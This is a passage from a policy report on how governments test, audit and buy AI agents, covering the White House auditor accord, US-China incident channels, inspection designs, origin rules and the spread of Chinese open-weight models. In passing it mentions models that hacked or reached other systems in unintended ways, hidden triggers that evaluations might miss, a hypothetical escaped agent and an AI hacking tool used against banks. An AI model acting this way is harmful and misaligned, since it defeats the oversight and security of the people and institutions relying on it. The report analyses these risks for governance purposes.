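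The institutes mainly wanted to compare their methods, not to rank the models. An agent's score depends partly on how many attempts it gets, how much text it may produce, and whether its tools work, so two laboratories that differ on these points can get different results from the same agent. The company hosting an open-weight model can also affect the result, as the earlier comparison of Kimi K2 services showed.

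Marking is another source of disagreement. Testers often have a second model judge the answers because people are slow and expensive. But that model may miss a harmful answer in a language it handles poorly, so the institutes also needed speakers of the language to check its marking. Translation can also change the task, since a request that would be an obvious fraud in Singapore may look like an ordinary payment in Kenya.

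For Austria, these exercises are evidence that the institutes are learning to run comparable tests. They don't commit any government to accept another's results, and none of the three tested for hidden triggers. The network could start by agreeing that every result should come with a record of the version, settings, number of attempts and marking method. Without that record, Austria couldn't tell whether a French score and a Japanese score for the same agent measured the same thing.

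### Whether American auditors could work for foreign governments

Private auditors may soon know more about the leading American AI models than any foreign government does. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

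The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Some of that work would be very useful to the Austrian ministry. Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways. Three signatories have disclosed incidents in which models did something like this. An auditor inside the company could find out why the controls failed, and might see training records that the company would never show a foreign customer.

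But the auditors report to the directors, and none of the four layers in the two-page accord entitles a customer or a foreign government to read the findings. The controls also don't cover a secret order from Washington, which an American auditor might be forbidden to disclose anyway. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. That doesn't give him control of the auditors, but his role is unlikely to reassure a government that worries about American intelligence.

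The audits can be credible even though the companies choose and pay their auditors. Investors all over the world rely on financial audits that companies pay for, because the auditors publish an opinion, follow public standards and can be sued, and because regulators inspect their work. Foreign governments could rely on AI auditors if similar rules applied to those auditors. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so such rules may follow.

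Until then, a large customer could set its own terms. Austria probably couldn't get OpenAI to accept an auditor Austria chose, but the EU's governments might if they bought together. They could ask for the full audit report on each version they use, prompt notice of faults found later, and the right to sue an auditor who hides a fault. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, so a ministry running its agent in either company's cloud would need separate terms for the cloud.

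### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to report

The United States and China have started to deal with faults that appear later, though only between themselves. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November.

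Before the next meeting between the US and Chinese leaders, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the countries' AI dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models and that a channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before the meeting, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

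The meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and produced little that a tester could use. President Trump said that he and President Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him as saying "we didn't get into the definition". The next day Bessent named a more specific result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this as one of the trip's main achievements but does not mention the alert channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

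A working channel would be valuable if an agent escaped and attacked systems in the other country, but it would do much less for a third country such as Austria. If a Chinese agent malfunctioned in Vienna, the agreement would not require Beijing to warn other customers. If Washington learned of a flaw through the channel, the agreement would not require it to pass the warning on.

States accepted a wider duty in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to notify any country that a release of radiation across borders may affect. Governments adopted it within months of Chernobyl. But radiation is hard to hide, and a warning doesn't help anyone release more of it, whereas a warning about a flaw in an AI agent may show attackers how to exploit it before users can install a fix. An agreement for agents would have to allow short delays before a warning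 and say who decides when a delay ends.

### Allies, a neutral laboratory or rival inspectors

The Common Criteria members have shown that recognition among allies is practical. The institutes in the AI network could build on this by sharing tests and telling one another about faults found later. Most of a supplier's secrets could stay with the institute that ran the tests. That institute would mainly be tempted to go easy on a domestic supplier, or on one from an ally that protects its country. This design would help Austria judge a Chinese agent, but it works badly if Austria is worried about the ally itself. Since Washington suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, European governments can't dismiss that worry as far-fetched.

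A neutral laboratory would let states avoid relying on any one bloc. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers an international organisation that would set standards and could monitor whether states followed them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body that would certify how well each state regulates its AI companies, with other states refusing imports from states that failed. Certifying regulators instead of models would expose fewer trade secrets, but it would leave Austria relying on the home state's regulator to test the agent.

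A laboratory that tested the models itself would have to hold weights from competing suppliers in one building, making it an extraordinary target for thieves. It would also be worth corrupting. More than 100 governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, partly because it was based in neutral Switzerland. The American and West German intelligence services secretly owned the company and had it sell weakened machines so that they could read customers' messages. A government that remembered this would want its own people inside the laboratory instead of relying on the laboratory's neutrality.

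The third design has rival states take part in the inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's AI development without learning each other's secrets, and finds that much of the necessary technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested. In an inspection of a single agent, the supplier might load the weights onto an isolated computer that both sides have examined. They would record the weights' fingerprint for later customers. The inspectors would bring tests that the supplier hadn't seen, and only agreed summaries would leave the building.

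Nuclear inspectors have worked on a very similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that would measure a classified component of a nuclear weapon and show only whether the component met an agreed condition. The owner must be sure that the equipment leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the owner hasn't rigged it. The same difficulty would arise with the computer that runs the agent.

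Rivals also need a strong reason to accept each other's inspections. China resisted American inspections of its accounting firms for years, then agreed in 2022, when Chinese companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. A supplier might similarly accept inspection if a large group of governments refused to buy without it.

| Design | Who might cheat | Secrets exposed | Strongest objection |
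| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition among allies | A tester protecting its own or an ally's supplier | Test methods and unfixed flaws | It fails when the ally is the suspect |
| Neutral laboratory | A state that infiltrates the laboratory | Weights from many suppliers in one place | One corrupted laboratory could mislead every customer |
| Rival inspection | A supplier that rigs the computer, or an inspector who steals from it | Flaws, and the weights if security fails | The inspector may keep a flaw to exploit |

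Unlike the other designs, rival inspection gives third countries a check by inspectors who want to embarrass the supplier and so have every reason to search hard. A clean result from them is more convincing than one from friendly inspectors, although they might still conceal a real flaw for their own use. If they falsely claim to have found a hidden trigger, the supplier can ask them to demonstrate it.

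Rivals can already test each other's open-weight models without permission. The American finding that no public attack hijacked China's GLM-5.2 is stronger evidence for Austria than the same finding from a Chinese laboratory would be. A Chinese agency would need OpenAI's consent to test GPT-5.5, and Washington might forbid the test even if OpenAI agreed.

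## How national decisions split the market for agents

A supplier that has to pass a separate examination in every country will skip the countries where it expects to sell too little. Bans, export limits and rules about a product's origin shrink the market further. Each government makes these decisions about its own systems, but together the decisions determine which agents a ministry in any country can buy.

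### Measuring the split

The most basic measure is which suppliers may sell in which states. Suppose there are two American suppliers, two Chinese suppliers and ten host states of equal size, which makes 40 possible pairings. If five states admit only the Americans and the other five only the Chinese, 20 pairings, or 50 per cent, are open. If every state admits one American and one Chinese supplier, the figure is also 50 per cent, but each ministry can switch between an American and a Chinese supplier. A good measure therefore also counts how many home states, meaning the suppliers' countries, a ministry can choose from. It should cover one use at a time, because a state may allow a Chinese chatbot but bar the same model from administering servers.

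Differing national rules can also increase the number of versions a supplier has to maintain. If one country requires local hosting and another forbids Chinese weights, a firm may need two agents built on different models, and testers have to examine both.

Agents from different countries may also be unable to work together. Suppose the ministry's patching agent finds a flaw and needs to warn the agent that runs a neighbouring state's border database. The two can probably exchange messages, since American and Chinese developers both support the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 as a common way to connect models to tools. But the neighbour may refuse credentials to an agent from a supplier it has excluded. Testers could measure the problem by giving pairs of agents fifty joint tasks and counting how many each pair is able and allowed to finish.

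### Origin rules that reach other countries

A host state's ban on a supplier directly stops that supplier from providing agents to that state. Rules about a product's origin reach further because they also apply to other companies' products that use the supplier's model. The American order against DeepSeek is one such rule, as it also covers products built with DeepSeek's models.

Suppose a firm in Munich builds the ministry's patching agent on DeepSeek's weights and also wants to sell it to an American agency that won't accept DeepSeek. The firm can maintain a second version on a different model or drop DeepSeek for all its customers. If the second version would cost €4 million a year and DeepSeek saves the firm €3 million, it will drop DeepSeek. The ministry then loses the DeepSeek version even if its own government had approved it. Counting versions would not reveal this loss, because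 the firm still sells one.

The reach of such a rule depends on whether it covers only the product or the whole company. A 2018 American law took the broader approach to Huawei. Since August 2020, it has generally barred federal agencies from signing contracts with any company that uses Huawei equipment as an essential part of any system, even one unrelated to its government work. A similar rule for AI would force the Munich firm to remove Chinese models from its own offices too.

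### Home states and suppliers that hold back

An agent's home state can also block foreign access to it, as Washington did when it suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026 and as Beijing may do under its draft export controls. Home states can also restrict the hardware that agents run on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, and requires licences for five more countries. A ministry in one of those countries could download any open-weight model but still have trouble finding a data centre to run it.

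Government limits on who can use a model can send customers to a rival. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the US government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 vetted organisations while companies were turning to cheaper Chinese models that anyone could get.

Suppliers also exclude some countries. ChatGPT's app was unavailable in China, Russia and some other countries in May 2025, according to the investment firm BOND. That September, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. Under that rule, a software firm in Singapore that is majority-owned by a Chinese company can't build an agent on Claude.

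### How Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China, but in 2025 it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and re-incorporated in Singapore, as China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) recounts. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

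China's National Development and Reform Commission then ordered Meta to reverse the purchase, even though Manus had moved to Singapore. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again. Its founders have taken back control, but in September it was still unclear who would own the company. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) mentions talks that could make the Chinese company Tencent its largest shareholder.

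A ministry that judged Manus by its owner's nationality would have had to change its decision several times in little more than a year. Manus ran on Chinese open-weight models when Meta bought it, according to The Decoder. A ministry that judged agents by the origin of their weights would therefore have barred Manus throughout, even when a rule based on ownership might have admitted it as American-owned.

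Unwinding Meta's purchase of Manus also put some customers' data at risk. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus told some users it would delete everything they had generated since Meta bought the company, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. A ministry in that position could have lost months of its agent's notes.

### What two House chairmen found in American companies

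American companies have been adopting Chinese models even as the US government excludes those models from its own systems. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, cited as examples Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

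Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. Its support assistant uses them and handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no allegation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken a law. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer.

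The chairmen warn of a repeat of Huawei. American carriers bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. The chairmen argue that models are even harder to trace, and the difficulty of finding products built on DeepSeek supports them. Their comparison is weaker on how hard replacement would be, because by their own account replacing a model can take months, while replacing Huawei's equipment has taken years.

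They also warn that cheap models will create dependence. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the risk is real for anyone who expects free upgrades. But Alibaba can't switch off the copies that Airbnb already runs.

The committees also found that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Research on hidden triggers suggests this is possible, both for Chinese models and for closed American ones. The committees may have stronger evidence than they published, because they attached a classified annex.

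The most alarming case in the report is a series of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that freely available weights help criminals, but a rule against American companies using Chinese models would not stop criminals from downloading them.

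*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's 12 recommendations. One is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Another is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. This would help the ministry find out which models its Munich supplier had used, provided the supplier filled it in honestly. The chairmen also want an American programme to build open-weight models, because they found no American open-weight model that competed on both price and performance.

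### Who uses Chinese models

The available figures on American companies seem to conflict. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers choose among competing models and pay by the token. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese models received 4.5 per cent of its token traffic in the first half of 2025, and more than 30 per cent of American companies' tokens in every week from 8 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that their share of American companies' tokens had reached 58 per cent by mid-July.

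The payments company Ramp, which can see what its business customers buy, found much less use. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, only 5.8 per cent of businesses that paid for AI in June used any platform like OpenRouter, and 96.4 per cent of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The share using such platforms was 6.1 per cent in July, according to Fortune (2026).

Both sets of figures can be right, because OpenRouter's customers are a small group of heavy users and a share of tokens is a poor measure of a share of spending. An OpenRouter analyst told Quartz that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the top American ones. If every other token on the platform cost as much as those top models, a 58 per cent share of American companies' tokens would be 12 to 36 per cent of their spending. The chairmen are right that use is growing fast, but most American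 businesses still buy mainly from American suppliers. Neither set of figures includes companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines.

Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits to the websites of 20 chatbot services in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research organisation RAND. American services received about 93 per cent of visits worldwide in August 2025. Chinese services passed 10 per cent of visits in 30 countries and 20 per cent in 11, and gained most in developing countries and those with close ties to China.

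Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use from data that its own products collect. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* gives these figures for the end of 2025:

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share |
| --- | --- |
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | About 43% |
| Ethiopia, Uganda and some other African countries | 11 to 14% |

DeepSeek's share was low in North America and Europe. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* attributes the pattern partly to restrictions on American services in several of the countries where DeepSeek is strongest. Microsoft sells competing services, but the explanation is plausible. Users in Minsk may have chosen DeepSeek because suppliers and governments had already blocked the alternatives.

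Chinese models trail American ones in web traffic but lead in downloads, which web traffic figures leave out, as Conversable Economist (2026) points out. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. In February, 70 per cent of new derived models on the site were built on a Chinese model. Downloads are a rough guide to use, because an automated test can download the same small model every night, while a bank may download a model once and run it for years.

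Some of the split would exist even without government decisions. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) examined scientific papers that relied on a single family of models. In 2026, after adjustment for other differences, 37.1 per cent of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China. Almost all of these researchers could have downloaded the same weights. Language, habit and colleagues' choices may explain the gap, so analysts shouldn't attribute every national difference to bans.

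These sources show which models companies and governments are getting used to, which will probably influence the agents they consider later. None of the sources includes a count of agents with administrator rights.

### Export packages and sovereign clouds

The US government is trying to win foreign customers for American AI as well as exclude foreign suppliers. Under a July 2025 executive order, the American AI export programme promotes packages of chips, data centres, models and applications from American companies. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to the programme by July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to NewKerala's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it chose the first 33 packages and invited companies to apply, from the end of the month, for help with specific foreign deals, as Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划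 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reported. Any help remains conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026).

An agent offered together with hosting and a loan can be a good deal for a state that lacks data centres. It is also harder to replace, because the government might have to renegotiate the hosting and the loan that paid for it. African states were in a similar position when Chinese suppliers offered them networks and financing together.

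Despite its size, the programme may do little to pull countries towards American agents. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could end up approving deals that the companies would have made anyway.

European governments are using public purchasing to reduce their reliance on American suppliers. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender for sovereign cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. The Commission judges bidders on eight objectives, including their exposure to foreign law and the origin of their supply chain. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control.

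These contracts give European companies customers and experience, but the sums are small. The tender is worth at most €30 million a year across all the winning bidders, and a single agent supplier could spend that much on verification alone.

### How much a supplier must sell to cover verification

Suppose a state charges suppliers for verifying their agents. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. An evaluation costs €5 million, and the supplier releases six versions a year, so it pays €30 million a year. If it earns a 10 per cent margin before this cost, it needs annual sales of €300 million in that country just to break even:

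€5 million × 6 ÷ 0.10 = €300 million

Suppose ten equal markets each require their own evaluation. The supplier pays €300 million a year in total and needs €300 million of sales in each market. If all ten recognise a single evaluation, the total falls to €30 million, or €3 million per market, and the supplier needs €30 million of sales in each.

| Arrangement among ten markets | Verification cost per market | Sales needed per market |
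| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten separate evaluations | €30 million | €300 million |
| One evaluation that all ten recognise | €3 million | €30 million |
| The same, plus a €1 million local test once a year | €4 million | €40 million |
| The same, plus a €1 million local test of every version | €9 million | €90 million |

In a small state where the supplier could make €40 million a year in sales, it would earn €4 million before verification costs. Without recognition, verification would cost €30 million, so the supplier would stay away unless the state paid 65 per cent more for the same agent. With recognition, the supplier would make a profit of €1 million. The state could then add its own search for hidden triggers once a year, but that would use up the whole profit, and the supplier would leave if the state repeated the search for every version.

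In large states, the effect is less competition. A country that spends €600 million a year on agents could support at most two suppliers if each needed €300 million in annual sales, but up to twenty if each needed only €30 million.

The required sales depend heavily on the margin. Without recognition, a supplier with a 40 per cent margin would need €75 million of sales, which would still shut it out of the small state. At the original margin, the state could cut the required sales from €300 million to €100 million by allowing only two versions a year, but its agent would be up to six months behind.

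Under recognition, a trigger that one laboratory misses goes undetected in all ten markets, a risk these figures leave out. The ten states could spend part of their savings on a second laboratory with different methods. Evaluating every version twice would cost €6 million per market, so the supplier would need sales of €60 million in each, still far less than €300 million. The small state would then have to contribute €2 million a year to keep the supplier.

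A developer that gives away its model as open weights has no local sales to recover the cost of testing from, so the ministry or firm that builds the agent has to pay for it. But ten small states that used the same release could share the €30 million testing cost without asking the developer for anything.

### What a split costs and what it protects

A split market leaves some ministries with weaker or more expensive agents. Chinese models trailed the best American ones in CAISI's tests, so a state that admitted only Chinese agents would probably get less capable ones, while admitting only American agents would often mean paying more. Attackers don't face these limits because they use whatever works. If the banks' attacker did use DeepSeek, South Korea's decision to block the chatbot in its ministries did not affect the attack.

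Duplicated testing wastes money and the time of scarce staff. If ten national teams each check whether an agent respects a maintenance window, they will all learn much the same thing. They would do better to divide the work and assign some of their staff to look for hidden behaviour.

The best argument for a split is that a single fault can't disable every government. Suppose two models each have an independent 2.6 per cent chance of containing a harmful trigger. If every government uses the first model, there is a 2.6 per cent chance that all of them are exposed. If half use each model, that chance falls to about 0.07 per cent, but the chance that at least half are exposed rises to about 5 per cent. A split would therefore lead to more incidents, but far fewer that affect every government.

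A division into blocs gives any one ministry little of this protection. If an Austrian ministry may buy only American agents and one of them fails, it gains nothing from Chinese agents that still work in Serbia. It needs an approved standby from elsewhere, as it would if a supplier withdrew, so the protection comes from variety within each country.

A government that can switch to another supplier may get better terms on data, notice of changes and continued service. If it joins one bloc, it can still play that bloc's companies off against each other, but it has less leverage over the home state they share.

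Protecting local suppliers can also preserve skills that a country would need in an emergency. Europe's share of new derived models fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, so its developers may need early customers. But a ministry more urgently needs people who can run, test and repair an agent, and they can learn those skills on foreign open-weight models. Buying a weaker domestic model for privileged work makes sense only if the ministry expects the model to improve or fears that foreign governments will withdraw the alternatives.

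### Blocs, a narrow split or open weights

The market could settle in one of three ways, and each would leave signs that outsiders could observe.

| Outcome | What would show it | Evidence by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two blocs | Allies copy each other's bans, origin rules cover private companies, and states recognise tests only inside their bloc | American export packages, and faster trade in AI goods with allies |
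| A split only for privileged uses | Governments exclude foreign agents from sensitive systems but leave other uses alone | The order against DeepSeek leaves private use untouched |
| A market held together by open weights | Strong models stay free to download, and governments run rivals' weights themselves | Chinese developers keep releasing weights, and American companies use them |

One reason to expect blocs is that Washington is tying its allies closer together. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with them, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Studies of Huawei also found that states under American protection were more likely to restrict the company. But a full division would require American companies to give up models that some of them now depend on. The clearest sign of such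 a division would be an American rule covering everything a federal contractor uses, like the one for Huawei.

A split limited to privileged uses fits the current evidence best. The House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, which is much narrower than a ban on all use. Such a split would also match the risk, because an agent that answers questions about bookings can do less harm than one that administers servers. But governments could gradually add hospitals, banks and universities to the list of sensitive users until it covered most of the market.

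Open weights could keep more of the market together, since a state can separate the model from its supplier and run it locally. Whether they stay available depends mostly on Beijing. Xi Jinping endorsed open source in July 2026 but stressed security and control in the same speech. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with control. Releases have continued even after the draft export controls. In November Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. The Chinese Communist Party owns the newspaper, so its praise suggests that the authorities were content with the release.

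American open models could serve the same purpose if they were good enough. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter supporting open models in July, according to Fortune (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. With strong open models from both countries, a small state could keep one from each on its own servers and depend much less on either government's permission.

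The most likely result is probably a mixture in which governments exclude rivals' hosted agents from privileged work, companies keep using whatever is cheap, and some ministries run foreign weights under local control. If China stopped releasing its best weights, this would change quickly, because many states would have to choose between an American service, a Chinese service and an ageing model they had already downloaded.
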